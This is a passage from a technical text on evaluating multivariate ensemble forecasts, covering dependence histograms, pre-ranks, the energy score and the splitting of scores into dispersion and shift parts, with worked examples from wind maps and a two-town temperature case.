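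At individual grid points, the ensemble was slightly under-dispersed. For whole maps, the location and scale histograms suggested that it predicted the average wind and its variation fairly well. But the dependence histogram showed that it severely underestimated how similar neighbouring points are.

A statistical correction at each grid point removed the under-dispersion. The researchers then turned the corrected values back into maps in two ways, arranging them either in the order of the original members, as at Tegel, or in the order of past observations. The first method made the band depth histogram almost flat, so a forecaster who used only band depth would have considered the maps calibrated. But the dependence histogram showed that the maps still underestimated how similar neighbouring grid points are. Using past observations reduced this error but didn't remove it. A test that remains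 valid however often the forecaster checks the results rejected calibration for dependence in all three sets of maps, but didn't reject it for scale in any of them.

The histograms overlap in what they measure. For the original ensemble, the observation's ranks for location and scale had a correlation of 0.70, while the ranks for band depth were almost uncorrelated with all the others. The use of ERA5 affects the size of the dependence error, because a reanalysis that smoothed the wind too much would make neighbouring points look too similar. Allen and colleagues expect station measurements to show larger errors overall.

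### Newer methods

*Casting Light on Dependency Structures in Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) ranks the observation separately for two variables instead of combining the ranks into one. Each forecast adds a count to a square grid, in the row given by the observation's rank for one variable and the column given by its rank for the other. If the variables are correlated, even a perfect ensemble fills this grid unevenly, so the reference is a second grid in which each member in turn takes the place of the observation. To isolate dependence, the method moves counts within the first grid until each variable's own histogram is flat, and then compares the two grids.

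For the European centre's forecasts in spring 2024, most of the mismatch came from bias and spread. After the adjustment, the forecast dependence looked good between heights of the 500 hPa surface at points 3° apart, and between the two components of high-altitude wind. Forecast temperatures at 850 hPa on consecutive days were too weakly correlated at short lead times. These results don't contradict the severe error in the wind maps, since the height of a pressure surface varies much more smoothly than wind near the ground. The method is practical only for two or perhaps three variables at a time, and even with two, the paper merges the ranks of 50 members into a five-by-five grid.

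Pre-ranks can also help train models. Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization*, trained neural networks with a proper score on 18 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs each, but the forecasts were still significantly miscalibrated for the pre-ranks they tested. They therefore added a penalty that approximates the area between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and that of a uniform distribution, the same measure u-pooling uses. The penalty improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

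Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, developed a pre-rank that measures each outcome's position along the direction in which the forecast varies most. In their simulations with normal distributions, it detected every type of fault they tried, including dependence errors that other pre-ranks missed. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, so unless the software fixes it, a constant bias could appear at either end of the histogram and look like under-dispersion.

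### The energy score

The energy score extends the CRPS to maps by replacing absolute differences with straight-line distances:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathrm{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared components. With one component, the score is the CRPS. It is proper and has the same unit as the observations, although variables with different units need rescaling first. In the two-town example, on average, the members are 7.88 °C from the observation of (24, 23) and two draws from the ensemble are 2.64 °C apart. The score is therefore 7.88 − 1.32 = 6.55 °C after rounding.

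The energy score needs the square root in its distance, because with squared distances it would reduce to the squared error of the forecast mean and ignore both spread and dependence. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026) follows a forecast hub in using the energy score but defines the distance as a sum of squares, presumably because the text omits the root.

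*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports the common criticism that the score is insensitive to errors in the dependence between variables. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, a forecast that treats them as independent has an expected score of 0.868, only 3% above the 0.843 of the correct forecast. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) argues that the relative change does not properly measure how well a score distinguishes forecasts. A 3% difference can be conclusive if it is large compared with its sampling error, but detecting it may take many forecasts.

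The energy score can serve as a pre-rank, but Allen and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same histogram for every fault. The observation usually had a higher score than the members, partly because each member, unlike the observation, is part of the ensemble used to compute its score.

### Splitting the distance for more than one value

The one-dimensional decomposition compares central intervals, which depend on quantiles. Vectors have no unique quantiles, so the decomposition doesn't apply to them directly. *Casting Light on Dependency Structures in Ensemble Forecasts* notes that in multivariate scores, even the contributions of single variables are hard to separate from the contribution of the dependence between them.

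The score for a single observation can be partly split into dispersion and shift. In one dimension, the dispersion part is the CRPS the forecast would receive if the outcome equaled its median. For a map, the counterpart of the median is the point with the smallest average distance to the forecast values. The energy score at this point can serve as the dispersion part, and the rest of the score, which is never negative, as the shift part. In the two-town example, the point is (19, 17), and the score of 6.55 °C splits into 0.80 °C for dispersion and 5.75 °C for shift. The shift has a direction instead of a plus or minus sign, here 5 °C warmer in one town and 6 °C warmer in the other. As in one dimension, the dispersion part measures the forecast's total width, so it can't show whether the forecast is too wide.

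For two complete distributions, the squared Wasserstein distance of order 2 still equals the squared distance between their means plus a remainder, but with several variables the remainder combines differences in spread, shape and dependence. For the ensemble that treats the two towns as independent, the remainder is 0.42, even though the mean and spread are right in each town.

The ensemble is too narrow for the average of the towns and too wide for their difference, so no single sign could describe this remainder. The forecaster can instead apply the one-dimensional decomposition to the average and the difference separately. The area metric has a minus dispersion component of 0.19 °C for the average and a plus dispersion component of 0.62 °C for the difference.
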